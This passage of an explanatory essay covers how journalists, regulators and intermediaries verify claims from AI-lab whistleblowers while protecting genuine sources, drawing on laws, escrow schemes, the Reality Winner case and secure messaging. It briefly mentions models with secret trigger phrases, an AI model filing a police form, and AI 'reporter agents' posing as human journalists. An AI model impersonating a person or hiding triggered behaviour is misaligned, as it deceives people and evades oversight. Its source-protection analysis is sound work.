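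The criticism seems right for verification purposes. Covering only risk staff makes sense if the aim is to protect people likely to understand what they saw, but colleagues elsewhere in the company may be the only other witnesses. A frightened employee also cannot easily judge whether a hidden behaviour might kill 50 people. Starting in 2027, SB 53 also requires the attorney general to publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, which could give verifiers some of the first public figures on tips from AI labs.

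The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar across the United States. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. The proposal was still not law in late August, when Sayidali and colleagues described the defence bill as its best chance of a vote.

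None of these laws provides a way to check whether a report is true, but they can change who reports. Suppose a regulator receives 20 genuine reports and 980 false ones. If legal protection persuades another 20 employees to send genuine reports, the genuine share nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.9%. Hoaxers have no job at the company to protect, so the law gives them little extra reason to write.

### Reporting inside the company

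A company can check an insider's claim more easily than anyone else because it knows who works there and has logs of who opened which file, but it also has the strongest reason to find nothing wrong.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for lacking specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. This objection grew stronger in 2026, after the disputed claim that legal advisers had resisted a wider inquiry into the wiki episode.

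Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy when Transformer's article appeared in late 2025. Anthropic's safety policy had already promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it. The Information reports that OpenAI later updated its procedure after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reports that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

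Karl Koch of AIWI wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer wrote about the proposal. These figures would help outside verifiers estimate how often a concern from inside a lab is justified. A company could improve its record by dismissing awkward reports as unfounded, so an outside auditor would have to check a sample.

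Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. A verifier can ask a claimed insider whether they did, and what answer they got. A dated reply from the company would be useful, but not having one proves little, since an employee who distrusts the legal team has good reason not to write to it.

### Asking for help without making an accusation

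Many newsrooms accept documents through SecureDrop, free software from the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation. A source connects through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, then uploads files and receives a random codename, which they can use to log in again and read a reporter's questions. The software hides the source well, but it gives the newsroom no evidence of where the source works, so reporters have to do all the checking themselves.

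Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, avoids much of this problem because it doesn't handle accusations. It is for people who have seen something at work that worries them but don't know whether the worry is justified. AIWI describes the procedure in *Third Opinion*.

1. The person writes a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify them or their employer, and sends it through Tor. AIWI advises rewriting it first with an AI model on the person's own computer, to disguise their writing style.
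2. AIWI helps to refine the question, through an anonymous inbox or on a call without cameras or real names.
3. AIWI and the person choose independent experts for that question, who must accept confidentiality terms before they see it.
4. The experts answer, and AIWI passes on any follow-up questions.
5. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

In AIWI's example, an invented employee called Tom asks whether his lab should publish its safety tests. AIWI helps him turn this into a question for experts about what such a decision should depend on and what other labs have done. The experts can give a useful answer without knowing who Tom is, or even whether he is real. AIWI asks him only to confirm that he honestly wants help and to say what type of organisation he works for, so that it can find experts with no ties to his employer.

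The service could catch honest mistakes before they become public accusations. An employee who misread a staged test as a real incident might learn that labs run such tests all the time. But the employee has to leave out details that would identify the lab, and an expert often needs those details. Answers can also take several weeks.

Journalists and lawyers can use Third Opinion too. A reporter with an anonymous tip could ask how worrying a particular test result would be, without naming the company. The experts' answer would apply only if the result was real, so the reporter shouldn't count it as corroboration. A hoaxer could also use the service to find out which story experts would consider alarming, although they would get much the same answer from a chatbot in seconds.

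### Holding a report until another one matches

The first person to accuse an employer takes most of the risk, so colleagues who have seen the same misconduct may all stay silent, each waiting for someone else to speak. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a remedy in *Information Escrows* (2012). A person deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if someone else deposits an allegation about the same wrongdoer. Koivula and Koch describe a similar option at Psst, whose users can store encrypted information and choose to hear from Psst only if other people raise similar concerns.

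Waiting for a match means some true reports never come out. Suppose each witness independently has a 10% chance of depositing a report. The table shows how often there would be enough reports for a match.

| Reports needed | 20 witnesses | 6 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 47% |
| 2 | 61% | 11% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% |

If only six people know a secret and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, escrow would rarely produce a match. The argument for escrow is that people are more willing to report if they know they won't be alone. If it raised each person's chance to 30%, the six would produce a match 58% of the time, which is better than the 47% chance that at least one of them would report under the ordinary system. It is unknown whether escrow makes AI employees that much more willing to report.

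Fake accounts can defeat the matching if the intermediary doesn't check who is depositing reports. One person can open two accounts, tell the same story in different words, and produce a match. Raising the requirement to five reports hardly helps, because a forger can open five accounts almost as easily as two, while five genuine witnesses may not exist. The intermediary needs proof that each depositor is an employee, and a limit of one account per employee. A forger would then need several real work accounts, or several employees willing to lie.

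A company could also use a fake account to find out whether anyone has reported it. It would deposit an allegation it fears is true and see whether the intermediary announces a match. To prevent this, the intermediary should question the second depositor thoroughly before revealing that a first one exists. Psst's option of contacting the user, instead of releasing the report automatically, gives a lawyer the chance to ask these questions.

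Deciding whether two reports match is harder for AI labs than for harassment, where two people can name the same offender. A rule that matches reports about the same company would match almost any two complaints about OpenAI. A rule that requires the same trigger phrase would miss two engineers who describe one secret test in different words. A person may have to read the reports to decide, which would reveal their contents to the intermediary.

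Reports from two genuine employees can also match because both employees heard the same rumour or read the same article. A match is stronger evidence if the dates show that both people deposited their reports before any public mention of the allegation.

### What each filter costs honest reporters

Requiring a name is probably the strongest filter against hoaxers, but it also drives away the most insiders. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are genuine, and requiring a name stops 95% of the false reports and 60% of the genuine ones. Staff then receive 57 reports, of which eight are genuine. The genuine share rises from 2% to 14%, but the channel loses 12 real insiders.

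If an expert needs half an hour to read each report, requiring names saves about 470 hours, or 39 hours (roughly a working week) for each genuine report lost. A regulator that would spend a week of staff time to learn of a concealed incident should accept anonymous reports and read them all. The percentages are invented, but a channel could estimate its own by accepting both kinds of report for a while and comparing them. A channel would lose fewer insiders if a lawyer checked the name and kept it secret, as in the SEC's programme, though some insiders can't find or afford a lawyer.

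Another possible filter is a deposit, which the channel would refund unless the report was frivolous. None of the channels in the first table asks for one. At $10 a report, someone who sent 14,000 reports would have to deposit $140,000, so this would work well against mass submissions. It would hardly deter a rival company that wanted to plant one convincing story. Honest employees would worry about losing the money if nobody could confirm what they said, and even more about the record that a card payment or bank transfer leaves.

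Perjury law burdens honest reporters less, because a false statement is perjury only if the person knew it was false. A nervous engineer may still read the perjury warning as a threat, but a lawyer can explain that an honest mistake is not perjury. The warning deters liars only if prosecutors can find them. It does little to deter a prankster abroad who has no lawyer, and nothing to stop an AI model from filling in a form, as Claude did with the Philadelphia police.

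Losing legal protection is an even weaker deterrent. FaceUp's *EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* notes that the EU's rules don't protect anyone who knowingly makes a false report. But an impostor never needed protection from an employer, so losing it can hurt only people who really work there. Member states are also supposed to punish people who knowingly make false reports.

Honest mistakes get past all these filters. Blake Lemoine, for example, gave his name and would presumably have sworn to everything he wrote about LaMDA. Only a reader who understands the technology can recognise such mistakes, so a channel for AI insiders needs expert readers whatever other checks it uses. Expert review requires nothing extra from the reporter except patience and answers to follow-up questions.

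The burden falls on the reporting channel instead. A regulator's experts, like curl's maintainers, would spend longer on good AI-written reports than on obvious junk. They could use AI models to read reports first, as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's transcripts. But a hoaxer can test a false report on similar models and rewrite it until it passes. A regulator that used OpenAI's hosted models to sort tips about OpenAI would also be sending those tips to the company's servers, so it would need a model it can run on its own machines.

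## How can checks avoid exposing or turning away a real insider?

A verifier who checks a document carelessly can lead an employer to the source, even if the verifier never learns the source's name. Too much suspicion may also make a real insider give up and never come back.

### How a check helped expose Reality Winner

Reality Winner was the NSA contractor who leaked the report that a forger later reused to try to fool Rachel Maddow. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) describes how the FBI found her. She printed the report at her workplace in Augusta, Georgia, on about 9 May 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept a few days later. The site has said that it received the document anonymously, so it had no name to reveal.

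On 30 May The Intercept told the NSA about its coming story and gave the agency a copy of the document. NSA staff confirmed that it was real. They also noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. An audit found that six people had printed the document. The agency then searched their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept. Garrick, an FBI agent, questioned her at home on 3 June, and she confessed. She was later sentenced to more than five years in prison.

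The emails had nothing to do with the leak. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, a second affidavit described them as a request for a podcast transcript and a reply confirming it. Such a request would mean little among thousands of employees, but with only six suspects it was enough to single one out.

BuzzFeed News also reports that a journalist had first sent a picture of the document to another government contractor to ask whether it was genuine, and had mentioned the Augusta postmark. The contractor told the agency about the conversation on 1 June.

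Handing over the copy seems to have done the most harm of the steps The Intercept controlled, because the creases led the agency to look for people who had printed the report. Mentioning the postmark was less excusable because it did nothing to help the contractor judge the document. If only one of the six worked in Augusta, the postmark would have identified her without the emails.

A more careful check might only have delayed Winner's arrest. Even from a verbal description, the NSA would have known which report was missing, and The Intercept published the document on 5 June anyway. Winner had also created the most damaging records herself, by printing the report at work and emailing The Intercept from her desk. A verifier can't remove such records but can ask a source about them before contacting anyone else. The Intercept couldn't do this because it had only an anonymous package.

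### Access logs and canary traps

Most companies log who opens, prints or downloads a file, so a verifier should ask the source how many people have opened the document and whether the source did anything unusual with it, such as downloading it.

It is safer to work with the evidence a source already has, because a request for more can create a new log entry. Suppose 300 employees opened a test report in the month it came out. An investigator would learn little from that list. But if a reporter asks for a clearer copy a year later, and the source is one of only two people who open the file that week, the investigator has just two suspects.

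In a canary trap, a company gives each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had caught someone this way, by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Twelve such gaps allow 2^12, or 4,096, different copies, enough to give everyone in a company of 3,000 a unique one. If a reporter pasted a passage containing five of the gaps, the company could narrow the 3,000 suspects to about 94.

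Retyping a leaked document removes any spacing that could identify the source's copy, but it keeps changes of wording. Paraphrasing removes those too, but can leave altered facts. For example, a company might put a test score of 41.3% in one copy and 41.4% in another, and reporting "about 41%" would hide the difference. An altered number can also mislead readers, because the one in the leaked copy may be wrong. Comparing copies from two sources would reveal the alteration, though few reporters have two.

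It is also risky for a reporter to send the company the file's cryptographic fingerprint to confirm a document, even though the fingerprint reveals none of the text. If every copy is different, each has its own fingerprint, and the company can look up whose copy it was.

### Checking the content without showing the document

The verifier can start by listing the facts the story depends on and finding someone who could confirm each one without seeing the document. If a memo says that a lab cut a safety test from four weeks to one, a reporter can ask a former employee how long such tests usually take, then ask the company how long it tested this model and whether the plan changed. These questions don't reveal that a memo exists, and many people who never received it might know the answers.

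The company still needs a fair chance to reply. OpenAI complained that it could not respond meaningfully to the wiki report without reading it. A reporter can address this objection by giving the company every allegation in full but withholding the document and its date, author and exact wording. Some risk remains, because a very specific allegation can identify a document as surely as a copy would.

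Outside experts are harder to consult this way. Bobby Hodges heard the Killian memos read aloud, so he couldn't judge their typeface. A reasonable compromise is to let a former employee read a retyped version in person without keeping a copy. Retyping loses the layout, but layout is easy to forge. Current employees are a poor choice because they may report the conversation, as the contractor in Winner's case did.

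Testing a model leaves records too. If a researcher types a secret trigger phrase into a company's chatbot, the company can search its logs for that phrase and learn that someone has leaked it. If only six people know the phrase, the test may endanger all of them. The researcher can avoid this by running the model on their own machine, but only if the company has released the weights. Otherwise, the researcher should ask the source how many people know the phrase before trying it.

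### The reporter who did not exist

A source also has to find out whether the journalist is real. In April 2026, "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy campaign group Encode, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) lists the warning signs. The email gave the planned article's full title, used loaded language and offered only written questions. It came from a general address for reporters, and searches found no Michael Chen connected with the site.

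An AI-text detector rated 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. Critics dispute the detector's accuracy, but the site's own code, which contained fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", is much stronger evidence. According to editing records, the median article review took 44 seconds, and the site published 42 articles that its software had marked as needing revision.

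Chen had also written to others. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says the campaign group received a request in February related to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". A Harvard professor had answered the site's questions and said publicly that he was pleased to share his thoughts.

The evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. Johnston found that the president of a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, was responsible for two of the four posts on X that linked to it. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future, a political committee whose main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which seems right.

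Leading the Future's reply, quoted by Obsolete, supported part of the accusation. The committee said it had not known about the site, but that an outside vendor who no longer worked for the committee appeared to have used it. This connects the site to someone the committee was paying, but not to any instruction from the committee or OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to political committees such as Leading the Future, that it does not direct Leading the Future, and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. It also objects to campaigns that hide who they represent. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes this account of the funding, because the head of the committee's sister group had named OpenAI among its "corporate funders". OpenAI continued to deny this.

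Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes the site as a clumsy failure that hardly anyone read, and reports that by August it had published nothing new since the exposure. An interviewer can still get information from a source without having readers. There is no sign that Chen was looking for whistleblowers, but a lab employee who confided in him would have been writing to software run by people with ties to the industry's lobbyists.

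### How each side can check the other

A source can't rely on Chen's warning signs, because a genuine freelancer may have no staff page and a better forger would add a personal address and a list of editors. The source needs to contact the journalist through a channel that the message's sender doesn't control.

1. On a personal device, the source types in the address of a news outlet they already know and finds the reporter's page. They ignore any link or phone number in the message they received.
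2. The source writes to the account on that page, or encrypts a message with the public key published there. Only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
3. The source makes up a phrase and asks the reporter to sign it with that private key.
4. The source creates a new key pair for this conversation and sends the reporter the public half. The reporter can then tell whether later messages come from the same person.

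An impostor can defeat a careless version of the third step by passing the source's phrase to the real reporter, saying "please sign this so I know it's you", and forwarding the signed reply to the source. The signed reply should therefore also name the accounts at both ends of the conversation, so that the source can see if the reporter signed it for somebody else.

Phone calls need a similar precaution because a caller can fake the number on the screen and copy a reporter's voice. The source should hang up, look up the newsroom's main number and ask for the reporter. The reporter can't safely check the source by calling the lab, and the source's new key doesn't prove employment, so the reporter still needs separate proof, such as a lawyer's confirmation that the source works there.

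GIJN describes MyPrivacyPolls Gray, a Harvard project still in development at the time, which lets a journalist create a form and publish its address. A source can submit information to the journalist's inbox without logging in or leaving a copy on the project's servers. The source still has to get the form's address from the journalist's own page, because an impostor could circulate a different address.

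### Hiding the fact that someone is writing

Encryption hides a message's contents, but an employer or internet provider may still see that someone contacted a newspaper. *CoverDrop* (2022) reports that workshops with journalists found no secure way for a source to make first contact. Sources usually began with an insecure message and then moved to a safer channel, by which time it might be too late.

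CoverDrop became Secure Messaging in the Guardian's news app in 2025. Every copy of the app regularly sends the newspaper a small encrypted message, which is nearly always an empty decoy. When a source writes to a journalist, the real message replaces the next decoy. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped develop the system, explains that the app pads all messages to the same length, so someone watching the network can't tell the source from other readers. The newspaper's server discards the decoys and passes on the real messages.

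The app also keeps a locked message store of the same size on every phone, whether or not the owner has used it, so someone who seizes the phone but lacks the passphrase can't tell whether the store holds any messages. A security firm reviewed the system in early 2024, according to Open Technology Fund's *About CoverDrop*.

The source can hide only among people who have the app. If 200 of a lab's 3,000 employees have it, a network observer has 200 possible suspects, and having the app is no reason to suspect any of them. Monitoring software on the phone could still record what the source types, so a work phone is unsafe. The system also doesn't show that the source is genuine, since any reader can use it.

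### Rejecting a real insider

Frightened employees may behave much like the delivery-app hoaxer. The figures in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much evidence each sign might provide.

| Sign | Genuine sources who show it | False sources who show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to give names | 60% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Writes badly in live messages | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
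| Disappears when pressed | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |

If the signs are independent, the chance that a source who shows all three is genuine falls from 30% to about 10%. That is a good reason not to publish, but a quick test of the model could still be worthwhile.

A newsroom that rejected anyone with even one of these signs would turn away 99% of false sources, but also 83% of genuine ones. If fear causes all three signs in the same people, it would lose fewer genuine sources, but still at least 60%. Hoaxers can also adapt more easily than honest sources, because a language model can fix their typing and invent a colleague but can't remove an engineer's fear of losing a visa.

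Verifiers may also reject real insiders for knowing too little, because someone with only partial information can look like a hoaxer who hasn't prepared. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that the people who contact Psst have "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle", and that some had important information but not enough to risk everything for.

A rejected source may not try again. Adolf Tolkachev kept approaching the CIA after it had ignored him five times, but few people are that persistent. A verifier can make returning easier by saying "I can't confirm this yet" and leaving an anonymous inbox open. Offering a choice of proofs and explaining why each is necessary also helps, because a source who won't name a colleague may be willing to have a lawyer check a contract. The verifier should record what they asked for just before a source disappeared, because silence after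 a demand for a passport is much weaker evidence of a hoax than silence after a simple question about the source's job.

### When the company calls the leak a fake

Convincing forgeries also help people deny something true. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, where they argue that fabricated recordings help liars escape accountability for real acts.

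In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

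Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

The tactic mostly failed against video. Three of four comparisons showed no clear gain, and the exception came just after the 2022 elections, when the politician blamed opponents. These results may be out of date, because fake video has improved a lot since then. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that calling genuine audiovisual evidence fake may work.

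Schiff and colleagues also compared calling the story fake with other replies. It gained more support than apologising but did not clearly beat a plain denial. Its effect on belief was also uncertain. In the last experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, had found no clear change. In separate work, they found that fact-checking could remove the politician's gain in support.

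Most leaks from AI labs are written documents, and the tactic worked against written evidence. The experiments concerned politicians, though, and people may be less loyal to companies. Even so, a lab risks little by adding "this was probably made with AI" to its denial, so the phrase shouldn't make a verifier doubt the document more than a plain denial would. A reason that others can check deserves more weight. For example, if the company says that a test log lists software it has never used, former employees can confirm or contradict that.

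Better authentication could make some genuine leaks easier to deny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how unsigned recordings become more suspicious as more genuine ones carry a cryptographic signature. If real and fake recordings are equally common, fakes never have valid signatures, and 90% of real ones are unsigned, an unsigned recording has a 47% chance of being real. If only 10% of real ones are unsigned, the chance falls to 9%.

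An insider's caution could also make a real leaked document look more like a forgery. For example, the insider may photograph a screen instead of exporting a signed file, because the file could reveal whose copy it was.

### Should a source have to give a name?

Journalists and whistleblowers disagree about whether sources should identify themselves. Mark MacGann, who gave the Guardian more than 100,000 Uber records and later went public, advises others to stay anonymous. At a seminar GIJN covered, he said that being named "completely transforms your life" and that employers now watch staff too closely for anyone to repeat what he did. Nearly all of Psst's new clients also want anonymity.

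Sandrine Rigaud, a former editor of the investigative group Forbidden Stories, told the same seminar that checking facts is easier with a source like MacGann, who is ready to explain the documents. She also wants newsrooms to be open about where leaks come from, so readers can judge for themselves. A named source can answer for mistakes, and a reporter can look into their past and motives, so a rule against asking for names would particularly help a planted source.

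The two positions are partly compatible, because Rigaud places much value on a source who will keep answering questions, and an anonymous source can do that through a two-way channel. A newsroom can also tell readers how a document reached it without revealing who sent it, provided the description doesn't narrow the list of suspects. However, anonymity does prevent a proper check of the source's history.

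That history matters little once a trigger works on a public model or the company admits that a memo is real. If the whole story rests on one person's memory of a meeting, the journalist or a lawyer they trust should normally know who that person is, even if the published article doesn't name them. Some genuine sources will refuse, and the journalist will have to leave out their stories until something else confirms them.

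The Winner case doesn't settle the argument. The Intercept didn't know her name, but the FBI identified her within days. If she had written through an anonymous inbox, the reporters could have asked how many people had printed the report and whether she had ever emailed the site from work.
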